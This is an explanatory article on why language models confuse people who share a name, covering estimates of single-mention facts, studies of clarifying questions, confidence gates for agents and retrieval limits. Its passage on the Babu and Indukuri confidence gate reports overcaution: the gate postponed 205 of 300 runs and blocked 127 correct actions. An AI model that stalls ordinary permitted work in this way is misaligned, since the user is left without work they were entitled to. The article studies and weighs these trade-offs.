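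The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen only once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only one for that person. About 20 percent of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave, and for these the model can only guess among 365 dates.

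The exact bound is lower than 20 percent by an amount that depends on the size of the training set. For birthdays, the reduction is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and about 2 points with 100 million, if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A finished product can still avoid such errors, because later training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know.

The theory assumes that each question has one correct answer, and namesakes break that assumption. Suppose the training text gives the singer's birthday 100 times and the engineer's once. Anyone who counts how often the text answers "When was Daniel Reed born?" will find 101 answers, so the question looks well covered even though the engineer's birthday appears only once. Counting by name therefore understates how many people a model knows from a single mention. (This extension to namesakes is an inference.)

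### How often models ask

A model that can recognise an ambiguous question may still not ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models identified between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether each question was ambiguous. When they were told only to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

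Those figures probably overstate the gap, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. Several newer models abstained on most names-only pairs in MHER, but that test explicitly offered "ambiguous" as an answer, so the difference could come from the newer models, the prompt or both. Offering the option explicitly takes a developer almost no effort, so it is worth trying first.

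A long conversation makes it harder to decide whether to answer, decline or ask. Earlier messages can show which person a user means, but they can also mislead. After ten messages about the singer, a user may ask about "Daniel Reed" and mean the engineer. To train a small model to ask clarifying questions, *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) adds ambiguous questions to the end of existing conversations, some on other topics. For example, a question might mention "the park" when it could mean any of several parks.

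Models that ask too often complete fewer tasks. Babu and Indukuri gave five models 60 office tasks in which the right action was clear but the right person, document or event often was not. When the models had to act, they chose the wrong target in 26.0 percent of runs. When a confidence gate allowed them to act only if one candidate was well supported and clearly ahead of the next, wrong targets fell to zero, but completed tasks fell from 74.0 to 31.7 percent.

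The gate postponed action in 205 of the 300 runs, preventing 78 wrong actions and 127 correct ones. Only 25 of those 205 runs involved tasks that nobody could have resolved without asking. Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, because they looked for them only in tasks with one plausible candidate. Fewer correct actions would be lost in a real conversation, where the user could reply and the agent could then finish the task. An extra question is reasonable before deleting a customer's record, but few people would accept one before opening a document. The test is small, and the researchers built it to contain ambiguous cases, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary office work.

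### A familiar name and an unfamiliar person

If a model's internal features for known entities respond mainly to names, abstention tends to fail for an obscure person with a famous name, such as an accountant called Michael Jordan. The features can activate for the name even when the model has little information about the person.

Confidence in an answer about a person should combine two probabilities. If a model can be right only when it has the right person, then:

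P(answer is right) = P(right person) × P(fact is right, given the right person)

Suppose a model assigns 99 percent probability to its answer for the singer's birthplace, but the chance that the question is about the singer is only 60 percent. The answer then has a 59 percent chance of being right. If the threshold for answering is 90 percent, the model should abstain, but it will answer if it compares only the 99 percent figure with the threshold.

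Asking the model whether it knows someone may not help. Li and Shi had models from three companies compare pairs of names and report which one they knew better. The three rankings agreed closely (a correlation of about 0.90), more so than any of them matched what models could correctly state. Li and Shi conclude that the models were reporting general fame rather than their own knowledge. The models almost never preferred an invented name to one they really knew, so self-reports can help detect some invented people. They are much less likely to help detect an obscure person who shares a celebrity's name. Self-reports also produce false alarms. In *When the Text Is Silent*, models claimed to recognise unrelated names.

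Repeating the question is another common check, and it works best for catching invented answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. But a model that has confused the engineer with the singer may give the singer's birthday every time, and the check will then wrongly suggest that it knows the answer.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found a related weakness when they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing false answers. The detection methods flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors, so they were most sensitive to answers where the reader already had a warning.

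Kim and colleagues propose asking the same question in about ten wordings that add no information. If any wording produces the right answer, the model can access the knowledge, and changing the prompt may fix the error. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. For namesakes, every wording should include the same description, such as "the petroleum engineer Daniel Reed". One correct answer would then suggest that the model has the knowledge but sometimes recalls facts about the wrong person.

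Confident errors that no rewording fixed were also the hardest to detect from the text of an answer. Methods that examined the model's internal state detected these errors better, so they are a reasonable place to look for a way to detect conflation.

A simpler safeguard would be to require the model to give a distinguishing fact about the person before it answers. For the engineer's birthplace, it would first have to state something that is true of him, false of the singer and absent from the question. If it could only repeat that he is a petroleum engineer, it should decline to answer. Nobody seems to have tested this rule, and a model could still make up the fact, so a program would have to check it against a source.

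### Looking the person up

A search can supply evidence that a model's memory lacks, and the MHER results show how much correctly attached evidence helps. But the search has to find pages about the right person first. If there are 100 pages about the singer for every page about the engineer, ten pages chosen at random have about a 9 percent chance of including one about the engineer. Search engines don't choose at random, but ranking by popularity would lower that chance further.

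Systems that search a database of entities have the same problem. *Towards Open-World Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Knowledge Graph* (2025) describes a system that first retrieves entities with similar names. Often, many are irrelevant to the question, so a second step ranks them by how well they fit the question's context. If the question is only "Where was Daniel Reed born?", there is almost no context to rank them by.

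Retrieving the right candidate doesn't ensure that an agent will choose it. Babu and Indukuri gave an agent a list of retrieved candidates before it acted, and it chose the wrong target in 26.0 percent of runs, the same rate as without the list.

Retrieved text can also make a model less likely to ask. Su and Cardie found that adding Wikipedia passages made the models' answers more accurate but their clarifying questions even rarer. MHER includes a more extreme case, three further tests in which the researchers replaced the evidence for each name with evidence about someone else and told the models so. The three GPT-5.6 models mostly abstained. Gemini had abstained on about 80 percent of the same pairs when it saw only names, but in these tests it abstained on less than 7 percent and was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Real search results don't come with a warning that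 they are about a namesake, and MHER didn't test whether models would notice this themselves.

Kalai and colleagues note that even when a model can search, a test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guessing if the results are inconclusive.

The model should therefore run a quick search on the name before asking which person the user means, because the search can reveal namesakes it would otherwise miss. The tool in *mimeo* uses search for this purpose. Once the user replies, the model can search again with the profession, employer or city they gave. If the second search still returns only pages about the singer, the model should say that it found nothing about the engineer.
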